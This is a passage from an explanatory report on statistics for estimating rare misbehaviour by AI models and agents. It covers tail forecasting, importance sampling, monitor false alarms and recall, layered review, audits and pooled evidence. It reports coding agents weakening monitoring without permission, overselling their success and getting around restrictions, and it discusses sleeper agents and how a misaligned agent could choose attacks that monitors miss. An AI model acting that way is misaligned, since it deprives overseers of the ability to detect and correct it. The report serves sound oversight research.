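For the main test, which used Claude models that are now superseded, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when going from 900 queries to 90,000. Some misses were very large, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. A simpler method that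 fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability would exceed a set threshold, when too few test queries had crossed it to estimate the share directly. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for forecasts using the bell curve. A third test used multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with 100,000 different system prompts. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. However, they acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not predict what it would do as an agent in a real task.

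The method needs fewer queries but may not need fewer transcripts. In most of the experiments, the researchers avoided sampling by computing the probability of one fixed harmful sentence directly from the model. This can understate the risk, because a harmful answer can take many other forms. When they counted real responses instead, they drew at least 100 for each of 10,000 queries, which is at least a million in total. An overseer can draw fewer responses by stopping early on queries that look safe, because only the ten riskiest queries affect the line.

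The forecast also depends on the tail keeping its shape. Ten points determine the line, so a different sample of queries can move the forecast considerably. A rare kind of query that works in a different way, such as a new jailbreak, may not appear among those ten points. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line by six orders of magnitude, and there is no comparable evidence that it stays straight that far.

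### Importance sampling

Another way to study rare behavior is importance sampling. The tester draws responses from an altered model that misbehaves more often, and corrects for the alteration by giving each response a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The sum of the bad responses' weights, divided by the total number of responses drawn, estimates the original model's rate of misbehavior.

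Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain question 1 time in 10,000. A tester who draws 500 ordinary samples has a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers. If an altered version of the model gives harmful answers half the time, 500 samples from it contain about 250. Harmful answers are 5,000 times as common in these samples as in the original model's, so each is given a weight that averages 1/5,000 to correct for this. Adding up the weights and dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000, the original model's rate.

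The correction works only if the altered model produces the same kinds of harmful answers as the original. Suppose 90% of the original's harmful answers are polite instructions and 10% are angry rants, but the altered model's harmful answers are almost all rants. The estimate will usually be about ten times too low, and nothing in the samples will reveal the error.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on outputs whose true probabilities they could measure. They asked how often random input would make a tiny language model, with one to four layers, choose a particular token as its next output. They picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and measured these probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples. Each method could then use only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary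 sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

The two importance sampling methods changed the inputs to favor tokens that made the target output more likely. One adjusted each position separately and did better on the smaller models. The other changed one token at a time, taking the others into account, and did better on the larger models.

Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the probability without finding any input that produced the output. They split the model's internal activations into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined them in every pairing. This turned 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate, but it can fail when bad inputs are hard to find. For example, a model might misbehave only when its input contains a secret password, which a search would be unlikely to find.

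Wu and Hilton computed their scores after applying a correction fitted using the true probabilities, which an overseer would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this correction. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no examples and returned an estimate of zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

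Parulekar and Liu added a method that reaches the rare event in stages. An event with a probability of 1 in 100 million, for example, can be reached in eight stages that each have a probability of 1 in 10. At each stage, the method keeps the internal activations that come closest to producing the target output and makes new variations of them. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, it was more accurate than recombination on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination did better because it tended to overestimate. An overseer deciding whether a model is safe to release may reasonably prefer overestimates.

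Both studies used a single output token, which is far simpler than an answer or an agent's transcript. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied 100-token passages in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories would write something very hard to read. Their method repeatedly cut a story at a random point, had the model write a new ending, and favored endings with a higher reading-difficulty score. They varied how strongly the method favored those endings and combined the results to recover the model's original probabilities.

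Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million ordinary stories, the method measured probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could. For the rarest outcomes, doubling the length of the runs still changed some estimates substantially, though probably not their order of magnitude.

This approach needs a score that improves gradually on the way to the rare event. Reading difficulty is such a score, but sabotage often has none. For example, a comparison in the audit-log code either drops the last command or doesn't, and code that almost has this bug may look like any other correct code. The overseer would have to invent a substitute, such as a monitor's suspicion score, and the search would then find transcripts that score high on suspicion, whether or not they contain sabotage.

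### Importance sampling on harmful answers

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues applied importance sampling to the kind of behavior that safety tests look for. They first asked five open models the same 313 harmful questions repeatedly. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely response was harmful for only 1.6% of the questions, but across 10,000 random responses to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A test with one response per question would have missed nearly all of this risk.

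To estimate the rates with fewer samples, they built a less safe version of each model by adding a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activations toward harmful answers. They kept the altered version close to the original, for example by having it write only the start of a response and having the original model finish it. The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For rates around 1 in 10,000, 500 samples were enough.

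Angell and colleagues then had another model reword the questions without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. Even a precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a very poor guide to how the model responds when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words. To account for this, Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded questions to forecast the worst cases among the remaining 70%, and the forecasts were close. Their estimates also count any harmful answer, whereas Jones and colleagues had relied on fixed sentences.

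The lowest estimates, some as low as 5 in a trillion, deserve more caution because 10,000 ordinary samples can't check rates much below 1 in 10,000. These estimates are accurate only if the altered model can go wrong in every way the original could.

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), released in November, measures how well altered models reproduce the original model's own rare responses. To get real examples for comparison, the researchers drew one billion responses from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, with 50 million for each of 20 prompts. They used simple text rules to find behaviors such as swearing or mentioning goblins, and chose 21 tasks in which the behavior occurred at rates from about 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100,000. An altered model had to show the behavior in at least 10% of its responses, using no more than twice the usual compute per response.

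No method gave accurate results with little compute. Writing a system prompt or adding a steering vector took little compute, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model. On one swearing task, prompting gave a KL divergence of about 25 from the true examples, which means the prompted model typically gave those examples probabilities tens of billions of times too low. The steered model mostly produced garbled text. Training the model on real examples lowered the divergence to about 3 but took 3.7 million runs.

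Across the benchmark, this training did as well as the methods that use less compute only after about a million runs. That many ordinary samples would contain about ten cases of a behavior with a rate of 1 in 100,000, enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of about two. For a single prompt at that rate, training an altered model therefore saves little or nothing over ordinary sampling.

In the benchmark, altered models closer to the true examples also gave more accurate estimates of the rate. This makes the savings that Angell and colleagues reported harder to rely on for other behaviors. Steering did badly on some behaviors even when they were fairly common, so success with harmful answers doesn't show that it would work for sabotage. An overseer can check by testing the method on a version of the behavior that is common enough to measure directly.

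Long transcripts make the problem worse, because small differences between the altered model and the original add up with every token. Xun and colleagues found that every method did worse on responses of up to 2,048 tokens than on the main benchmark, which limited responses to 50 tokens. An agent's transcript can be hundreds of times longer than that 2,048-token limit. For coding agents, the practical options are still to run many episodes or to find tasks on which sabotage would be more common.

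### Judging the rare cases

All of these methods need a judge to decide which responses are bad. When bad responses are rare, even a very accurate judge can be wrong about most of the ones it flags. *The First Positive* gives the example of a medical condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. If a test for it gives one false positive per 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% of positive results are correct. If the test also misses 10% of real cases, that figure falls only slightly, to 4.5%.

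The same thing happens when a judge measures a model's misbehavior rate. If a judge wrongly reports sabotage in 1 of every 10,000 innocent transcripts, a model that never sabotages will seem to do so at that rate. People can usually remove these mistakes by checking the few transcripts the judge flags, but to find sabotage the judge missed, they would have to read the transcripts it passed. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model could misbehave in ways the judge misses entirely.

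Judge errors matter more when a method searches for rare behavior, because the search also finds text that the judge scores wrongly. When Dorman and colleagues searched for stories that were hard to read, many of the highest scores went to nonsense, such as a character named "Trurururu" with the same syllable repeated dozens of times. The scoring formula treats long words as difficult, which works for normal prose but not for text like this. A search for sabotage could similarly find transcripts that look suspicious to an AI judge but contain no sabotage, and they would all count toward the estimated rate.

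The rule of three also applies to testing the judge. To show that its false alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, the judge must raise no false alarms on about 30,000 transcripts known to contain no misbehavior.

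## Setting alarms on live traffic: false alarms, missed cases and audits

Testers know how many bad transcripts are in a test set they built, but the number in live traffic is unknown and usually very small. A large developer's agents might produce a million transcripts in a week, so the overseer has to decide how suspicious a transcript must look before a person reads it. A low threshold gives reviewers too many false alarms to read, but raising it lets more sabotage go undetected.

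### Most alarms are false

Suppose 10 of a million transcripts contain sabotage, and the monitor has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It flags 8 of the transcripts with sabotage and about 1,000 of those without it, so fewer than 1% of its flags are right. A flag is very strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 800, but the prior odds of sabotage were about 1 to 100,000. Multiplying them by 800 gives odds of about 1 to 125 that a flagged transcript contains sabotage.

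Better recall barely changes this. A monitor that caught all ten transcripts that contain misbehavior would raise 1,010 flags, 10 of them correct. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold helps much more, because 8 of 108 flags would then be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 8 in a million.

False alarms also take up reviewers' time. At ten minutes per flag, 1,008 flags take 168 hours, or 21 hours for each transcript found to contain misbehavior. One person working 40 hours a week can clear 240 flags, so reviewing the flags from a million transcripts a week takes more than four people. With only three, the backlog grows by 288 flags a week, and after ten weeks a new flag waits four weeks for review.

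Detection delay matters because AI companies often review their agents' internal work offline, after the agents have acted. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organization GovAI, recommends that companies report the time between an attack and its detection.

An overseer can instead set the monitor's threshold by how many flags people have time to read. If reviewers can read 100 flags per million transcripts, the false alarm rate can be at most about 0.01%. The monitor's recall at that threshold is then what matters, and it may be far below the figure its developer advertises.

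### Why AUROC hides the problem

A false alarm rate above 0.1% would mean more than 1,000 false flags per million transcripts. But AUROC, the measure from the section on what the monitor reads, mostly reflects recall at those higher rates. It averages recall over every false alarm rate from 0 to 100%, so a monitor's recall at rates below 0.1% can change its AUROC by at most 0.001.

Two monitors with the same AUROC of 0.90 can therefore catch very different shares of guilty transcripts at the same false alarm rate. One might score 80% of guilty transcripts above every innocent one and score the other 20% no differently from innocent ones. Another might score guilty transcripts 1.8 standard deviations higher on average, with the scores in both groups following a bell curve. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the first monitor catches 80% of guilty transcripts and the second catches 10%.

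Real classifiers show the same gap. Anthropic researchers built classifiers to detect sleeper agents, which are models that misbehave only when they see a trigger, with AUROCs of 97% or higher. One classifier had a recall of 97% at a false alarm rate of 5% and 89% at 1%, but only 26% at 0.1%. If ten transcripts in a million contained misbehavior, this classifier would catch about nine of them with about 10,000 false alarms at the 1% rate, or two or three with about 1,000 false alarms at the 0.1% rate.

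When AUROC falls slightly, recall at a low false alarm rate can also fall sharply. *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* reports an AUROC of 99.3% in training and 93.9% on a separate test set of coding tasks. If the scores for harmless and misbehaving transcripts followed bell curves of equal width, recall at a false alarm rate of 0.1% would drop from about 65% to about 18%.

Half of the transcripts in each of those datasets contained misbehavior, which makes any monitor look more precise than it would be in use. On such a dataset, about 94% of the flags from a monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate are correct. On the million live transcripts, the same monitor would raise 50,000 false flags and 8 correct ones.

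Developers can avoid these problems by reporting recall at a fixed, low false alarm rate, such as 0.1% or 0.01%. This requires many innocent transcripts. A test with only 200 can't measure a false alarm rate of 0.1%, because one false alarm would be 0.5%. If 10 of 10,000 innocent transcripts score above the threshold, the estimate is 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

Live traffic makes it easy to estimate a monitor's false alarm rate. When misbehavior is very rare, almost every transcript is free of it, so the share that the monitor flags is close to that rate, even if nobody has labeled the transcripts. Recall is much harder to measure because it requires transcripts that contain misbehavior.

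### Layers of review

Developers can reduce false alarms by running several monitors in sequence, with each one passing on only what it flags. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system for the company's internal agents. Activation probes, which read a model's internal state, run first, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation. People handle the response.

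The table follows the same million transcripts through three such stages. The percentages are invented for illustration.

| Stage | Guilty passed on | Innocent passed on | Guilty remaining | Innocent remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | – | – | 10 | 999,990 |
| Probe | 95% | 2% | 9.5 | 20,000 |
| Reviewing model | 90% | 5% | 8.6 | 1,000 |
| Investigating agent | 90% | 5% | 7.7 | 50 |

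People now receive about 58 transcripts instead of 1,008, and about 13% of the 58 contain misbehavior. The system also saves computing time, because the probe, which needs little compute, runs on every transcript, while the investigating agent reads only about 1,000.

However, every stage misses some transcripts that contain misbehavior, and later stages can't recover them. Each stage in the table catches at least 90% of the such transcripts it receives, but overall recall is 95% × 90% × 90%, or 77%. With four stages at 90% each, it would be only 66%. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, even if that means passing on many transcripts without misbehavior.

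Human reviewers can also miss guilty transcripts. If they recognize 90% of those that reach them, overall recall falls from 77% to 69%. If they do no better than Shenoy and colleagues' auditors, who had 51% recall and a 31% false alarm rate, they will escalate about 4 guilty transcripts and 16 innocent ones.

Each percentage in the table applies only to the transcripts that reach that stage. A developer can't measure each monitor on ordinary traffic and multiply the results, because the innocent transcripts that the probe passes on are the ones that most resemble sabotage. An agent doing authorized security testing, for example, may set off every monitor for the same reason. If the reviewing model passed on half, instead of 5%, of the innocent transcripts it received, the investigating agent would have to read 10,000 of them.

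If the overseer runs two monitors side by side and acts when either raises a flag, recall rises, but so does the number of false alarms. Two monitors that each miss 20% of the transcripts that contain misbehavior would together miss only 4%, provided their misses are independent. Copies of the same model tend to miss the same transcripts, so together they would be likely to miss more than 4%.

A monitor may also share the faults of the agent it watches. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) points out that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. It proposes that evaluators test a monitor's trustworthiness separately from its ability to detect a rogue agent.

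They also list coverage as a separate claim, since a monitor can't catch anything in a run it never reads. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside test that focused on what share of agent activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could disable or subvert the monitoring.

Published figures often cover only part of this chain. According to GovAI, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts made to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do, but not how often those transcripts reach a person. Later filters can discard flagged transcripts. In the table, the share flagged would be 95% and the share reaching a person would be 77%.

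GovAI recommends that companies publish three percentages: the share of outputs they monitor for each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. Multiplying them gives a rough estimate of recall for the whole system. With 95% coverage, 77% of attacks reaching review and 90% of those escalated, the estimate is 66%. The true figure is lower if agents misbehave more often where nobody is monitoring.

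### Auditing the runs that no monitor flagged

To look for misses, OpenAI sends a random 5% of unflagged runs on for review.

Such a sample is unlikely to contain any one missed transcript. In the first example, the monitor missed 2 of the 10 guilty transcripts. A 5% sample leaves out each of them with probability 0.95, so the chance of including at least one is

1 − 0.95² = 0.0975

or about 10%. If the reviewer of the sample recognizes sabotage 80% of the time, the chance of finding one falls to about 8%. It may be lower still, because these are the transcripts that have already fooled one monitor.

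The audit also requires reading about 50,000 transcripts, roughly 50 times as many as the monitor flagged, so AI reviewers have to read most of them. If their false alarm rate is 0.1%, they will wrongly flag about 50 transcripts.

A large audit can find no missed cases even when the monitor has missed most of them. If the monitor had missed 59 transcripts containing misbehavior, a random 5% sample of the unflagged transcripts would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Finding none therefore rules out 59 or more misses at 95% confidence, assuming the reviewers make no mistakes, but not 58. Since the monitor caught 8, its recall could still be as low as 8 in 66, or 12%. To show with the same confidence that the monitor missed no more than 8, and so caught at least half, the overseer would need to review about 28% of the unflagged transcripts and find no misbehavior.

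Finding one transcript with misbehavior is more informative. It suggests that the monitor missed about 20 such transcripts, because the sample covers a twentieth of the traffic, although the 95% interval runs from 1 to about 110. The transcript itself may be more useful than the estimate, because it shows the developer a kind of misbehavior that the monitor can't yet detect.

Audits are better at exposing a persistent weakness than a single incident. If the monitor misses two guilty transcripts every week, auditing 5% of transcripts each week takes about 30 weeks to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. By then the monitor will have missed about 60. If an agent attempts sabotage only once, the chance that the audit includes that transcript is at most 5%.

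An overseer can find more missed cases by concentrating on transcripts that almost triggered an alarm. Suppose each missed transcript has a 50% chance of being among the 1% of unflagged transcripts with the highest suspicion scores. If there are two misses, there is a 75% chance that at least one is among those 10,000 transcripts, and reading them all takes a fifth of the reading. The overseer might also sample more transcripts from agents with access to security systems or model training, where sabotage would do the most harm.

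Some of the audit should still be random, because a new kind of sabotage may get a very low suspicion score. An agent that knows how the overseer chooses suspicious transcripts can also try to look ordinary, but it can't predict a random draw. If the overseer samples groups of transcripts at different rates, it can estimate the total number containing sabotage by counting each one it finds as one divided by its group's sampling rate. For example, a transcript containing sabotage found in a 2% sample represents about 50.

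### The sample behind a recall figure

OpenAI reports that its system caught 79.6% of recorded incidents in tests. That percentage fits 74 out of 93 incidents, a count inferred here from the rounding, which would give a 95% interval of about 70% to 87%. But 39 out of 49 also rounds to 79.6% and would give an interval of about 66% to 89%, so the precision of the recall figure can't be judged without the number of incidents tested.

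Precise estimates take more incidents than most developers are likely to have. Measuring a recall near 80% to within 3 percentage points either way takes about 680 incidents. Detecting an increase in recall from 80% to 85% with 80% power takes about 710 incidents for each version of the monitor, if the two versions are tested on different incidents. Fewer may be enough if both are tested on the same incidents, because the comparison then depends only on those where their results differ.

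The estimate is even less precise if the incidents are related. Suppose the 93 incidents came in groups of five, each involving the same model and a similar task, and results within a group had a correlation of 0.3. Under the previous section's correction for families of prompts, they would count as about 42 independent incidents, and the interval would widen to roughly 65% to 89%.

Even a larger collection of incidents will tend to leave out the best-hidden misbehavior, because someone or something has to notice an incident before anyone can record it. If the developer used the incidents to improve the monitor, its recall will be higher on them than on new incidents.

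GovAI makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's earlier report that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This is weak evidence of high recall if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. Suppose live traffic contains 50 obvious cases and 50 subtle ones, and the monitor catches all of the obvious ones and 10 of the subtle ones, so its true recall is 60%. If employees report 20 cases, all obvious, the monitor will have caught all 20. The usual calculation would then put its recall at 86% or more with 95% confidence.

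The comparison would work if employees were equally likely to notice every kind of misbehavior. They would then report 10 obvious cases and 10 subtle ones on average, and the monitor would have caught about 12 of the 20, which matches its true recall. A developer can get closer to that condition by having people read randomly chosen transcripts, but the readers will find very few cases when misbehavior is rare.

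### Why synthetic attacks can mislead

Synthetic attacks let developers test a monitor on as many transcripts of misbehavior as they want, including kinds of sabotage that nobody has yet seen in use. A developer could make 680 such transcripts to measure recall to within 3 percentage points. The result would apply to those synthetic attacks, and real ones may be different.

A monitor's recall in testing can differ from its recall in use just because the mix of attacks is different. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of blatant attacks and 30% of subtle ones. If 80% of the synthetic attacks are blatant, its measured recall is 82%. If 80% of real attacks are subtle, its recall in use is 43%. Adding more synthetic attacks with the same mix would narrow the confidence interval around 82% without moving the estimate toward 43%.

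A misaligned agent might also choose its attacks. If it learns which kind the monitor tends to miss, it can use only that kind, and the relevant recall becomes 30%. Developers should therefore report recall separately for each kind of attack, because an average can hide a kind that the monitor almost never catches. They should also report the number of transcripts behind each figure.

Synthetic attacks can also be easier to detect than real ones because of how they are made. A developer might instruct a model to sabotage a task, or insert a harmful command into a transcript of honest work. The instructed model may write about its plans more openly than an agent that wants to avoid detection, and the inserted command may not fit the rest of the transcript. A monitor that detects attacks by these signs will do better on the test than on real sabotage.

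Recorded incidents avoid this artificiality. In March 2026, OpenAI said that its internal agents were sometimes too eager to get around restrictions in order to finish a task, and that it had seen no motives beyond the task. Such incidents can test whether a monitor catches an overeager agent, but passing that test is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch an agent trying to conceal sabotage.

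GovAI recommends that companies make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they are worried about, because the other detection figures are informative only if the synthetic attacks are realistic. Nobody can fully check the resemblance before a real attack occurs. A partial test is to mix synthetic attacks with real transcripts and ask reviewers which ones are synthetic. If reviewers can easily tell, a monitor might be using the same clues. The synthetic attacks may still leave out the methods a real saboteur would use, even when reviewers can't tell them apart from real transcripts.

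Companies can also send synthetic attacks through the live system without telling the reviewers. Unlike a laboratory test in which many transcripts contain misbehavior, this tests whether reviewers recognize an attack when nearly everything else in their queue is a false alarm.

Outsiders can do little of this from published reports. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. It also recommends making internal agent monitoring one of the first things they assess, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

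### Rates from real traffic

Public figures on real traffic differ enormously. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organization Transluce counted two behaviors: weakening monitoring or review without permission, and overselling success. Its AI judge called a case severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into a product.

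The headline rate of about 2% for each behavior comes entirely from one of the two collections of sessions:

| Collection | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, a public dataset | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own agents | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Combining the collections gives a rate of about 1.1% for each behavior, but that average describes neither collection well. Sampling error can't explain the gap between them, since the 95% interval for monitor evasion in SWE-chat is about 1.5% to 2.3%. Differences in the models, tasks or users might explain it. An overseer who used one collection's rate to estimate the other's could be badly wrong.

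The rate of misbehavior also affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. At the SWE-chat rate of 1.9%, a monitor with 80% recall and a 0.1% false alarm rate would be correct in about 94% of the sessions it flags. At a rate of 10 transcripts with misbehavior per million, it would be correct in less than 1%.

OpenAI's figures from March 2026 are much lower. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking that read the agents' actions and reasoning after each session and sent suspicious cases to people. Across tens of millions of trajectories (records of agent runs), OpenAI reported about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level.

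If there were 20 million trajectories, the moderate alerts came to 1 in 20,000. Transluce's rate of severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat is about 380 times as high, but that ratio doesn't measure how much better OpenAI's agents behaved. Transluce counted sessions that met its judge's definition of two particular behaviors, while OpenAI counted alerts under its own severity scale, for different agents doing different work. OpenAI's count may also include false alerts, and it leaves out any misbehavior the monitor missed.

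None of the 20 million trajectories triggered an alert at the highest level. If the trajectories are independent, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 1.5 in 10 million on the rate of such alerts. Dividing by the monitor's recall gives an upper limit on the rate of top-level misbehavior itself, which is about 1.9 in 10 million at 80% recall and 1.5 in 100,000 at 1%.

The same uncertainty applies to how many serious cases had already happened. If the monitor had a recall of 80%, it would have missed both of two serious cases only 4% of the time, so a count of zero would be good evidence that there was at most one. If its recall was 20%, there could have been as many as 13 serious cases, and the monitor would still have had a chance of just over 5% of missing them all.

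The count also leaves out trajectories that the monitor didn't read. OpenAI put these at less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic, mostly from custom or local setups. Out of 20 million trajectories, that could be up to 20,000. The monitored trajectories are weak evidence of how agents behave in the unmonitored ones, particularly if an agent can tell which setups are unmonitored.

A count from March also does not cover later models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior that the company had observed in the previous six months. When a developer replaces an agent, clean transcripts from the old agent bound the new one's misbehavior rate only if the two behave alike, which the developer has to test.

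## Pooling weak evidence across episodes

A monitor can be too unreliable to establish misbehavior in any single transcript, but its flags across many transcripts can still support a conclusion about whether the model misbehaves. Suppose a model that never sabotages its work would trigger the monitor about 800 times in 80,000 transcripts, and the audit-log agent triggers it 900 times in the same number. The 100 extra flags are strong evidence that the agent sometimes sabotages its work.

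### Counting the extra flags

When a model misbehaves in a share ε of its episodes, the monitor flags a share t of those episodes and a share f of the rest. The overall flag rate is therefore

(1 − ε)f + εt = f + ε(t − f)

The overseer counts flags and accuses the model if the count is higher than an innocent model would reach 5% of the time. If q is the flag rate of the misbehaving model, a test with 80% power needs about

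n = [1.645√(f(1 − f)) + 0.842√(q(1 − q))]² / (q − f)²

Suppose the model misbehaves in 1 episode in 1,000, and the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The flag rate rises only from 1% to 1.089%, so the test needs about 80,000 transcripts. Among that many, the monitor would flag about 800 from a model that never misbehaves, with a standard deviation of 28, and about 871 from the misbehaving model.

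When false alarms greatly outnumber true ones, the formula simplifies to n ≈ 6.2f/(εt)². Halving the misbehavior rate ε quadruples the number of transcripts needed, because it halves the number of extra flags without reducing the random variation in the false ones.

The test needs far fewer transcripts if the monitor never raises a false alarm. One flag is then enough to show that the model misbehaved, so the overseer needs only enough transcripts for an 80% chance of getting one. If each transcript has a 0.0009 chance of being flagged, solving (1 − 0.0009)^n = 0.2 gives about 1,800 transcripts. Halving the misbehavior rate now only doubles that number.

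| False alarm rate | Transcripts needed (ε = 0.001, t = 0.9) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 80,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 3,000 |
| 0 | 1,800 |

In the top rows, cutting the false alarm rate tenfold helps about as much as collecting eight times as many transcripts. It usually takes much less work, because a second reviewer has to read only the flagged transcripts. If that reviewer dismisses nine out of ten false flags and keeps the true ones, 10,000 transcripts with about 110 reviewed a second time are as useful as 80,000 without a second review. The gains shrink once false flags are rarer than true ones, as the bottom rows show.

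A second reading helps only if the reviewer can tell sabotage from an honest bug. If reviewers were no better than Shenoy and colleagues' auditors at their stricter threshold, detecting sabotage in 1 episode in 1,000 would take about 33 million transcripts.

The best threshold for this test may differ from the best one for alarms. For rare misbehavior, the overseer should make f/t² as small as possible. Of the three settings given earlier for the sleeper-agent classifier, the one with a 1% false alarm rate needs the fewest transcripts. The 5% setting needs more than four times as many. The 0.1% setting needs about a sixth more, but it would send reviewers far fewer false alarms.

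With a fixed number of transcripts, the same arithmetic gives the lowest misbehavior rate a test can detect. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, call this the detection limit. Their example is a privacy test that wrongly flags 1 record in 1,000. Among 1,000 records, a few more flags would not stand out from the one expected by chance, so the test can miss a leak that affects several people. They want testers to report this limit along with any clean result. All these figures assume the overseer knows f exactly, which is rarely true.

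### Three ways to combine scores

Flagging transcripts loses information, because a transcript just above the threshold counts as much as one far above it. An overseer can instead use the suspicion scores themselves. Suppose the scores of innocent transcripts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of guilty transcripts follow the same curve shifted up by μ.

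If the overseer knows both ε and μ, the best method is to add up log likelihood ratios. Any given transcript from a misbehaving model is probably innocent, so the ratio for a score x has to average over both possibilities:

1 − ε + ε e^(μx − μ²/2)

With ε = 0.001 and μ = 3, a score of 2 has a ratio of 1.003 and provides almost no evidence. A score of 4 has a ratio of 2.8, and a score of 5 has a ratio of 37. The sum therefore depends mostly on the few highest scores, but thousands of middling scores can also add up.

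Researchers already use this kind of mixture to estimate how much of the text in a collection was written by AI. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), a study of peer review, applies a method by Liang and colleagues that treats each sentence as written by either a human or a language model. The method finds the AI share that best fits all the sentences together, without having to decide who wrote any particular sentence.

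An overseer looking for sabotage usually knows neither ε nor μ. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, warn that the likelihood ratio test may fail if the tester gets these values wrong.

A simpler method is to look only at the transcript with the highest suspicion score. This works when misbehavior is rare but blatant. However, the highest score among transcripts without misbehavior also rises as the collection grows. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%, the highest score has to exceed 4.4 among 10,000 transcripts and 5.3 among a million.

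Higher criticism is a compromise that needs no estimate of ε or μ. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea with a story about a young researcher who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 of them are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results was itself surprising, and Donoho and Jin extended this to every possible significance level:

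1. Give each transcript a p-value, which is the share of innocent transcripts that would score at least as high.
2. For each cutoff a, find S(a), the share of transcripts with a p-value of a or less. For an innocent model, S(a) should be close to a.
3. Calculate how many standard deviations S(a) is above a, which is √n × (S(a) − a) / √(a(1 − a)).
4. Take the largest of these values over all cutoffs up to one half.

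Because the method tries many cutoffs, the threshold for significance at the 5% level is higher than the usual 1.645. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, give thresholds of 3.17 for 1,000 scores and 3.30 for 125,000, using a version that skips p-values below 1/n. Including those p-values lets a single extreme innocent score dominate the result, and raises the threshold for significance at the 0.1% level from about 5 to about 30.

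In their 2004 paper, Donoho and Jin simulated a million scores, of which 1,000 were shifted up by 2.04. At a 5% significance level, averaging all the scores would detect the shift about 65% of the time, looking at the highest score about 43%, and higher criticism roughly 90%. Higher criticism does better because it can use a cutoff such as 3.5. About 233 of a million unshifted scores would exceed that cutoff, while about 304 do in the simulated mixture, which is 4.7 standard deviations more.

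The best cutoff is well above the typical score of an episode with misbehavior. About half of these episodes score above 2.04, but so do more than 20,000 others, and the misbehavior raises the count above that cutoff by only 3.4 standard deviations. A higher cutoff includes fewer episodes with misbehavior, but they make up a much larger share of the episodes above it.

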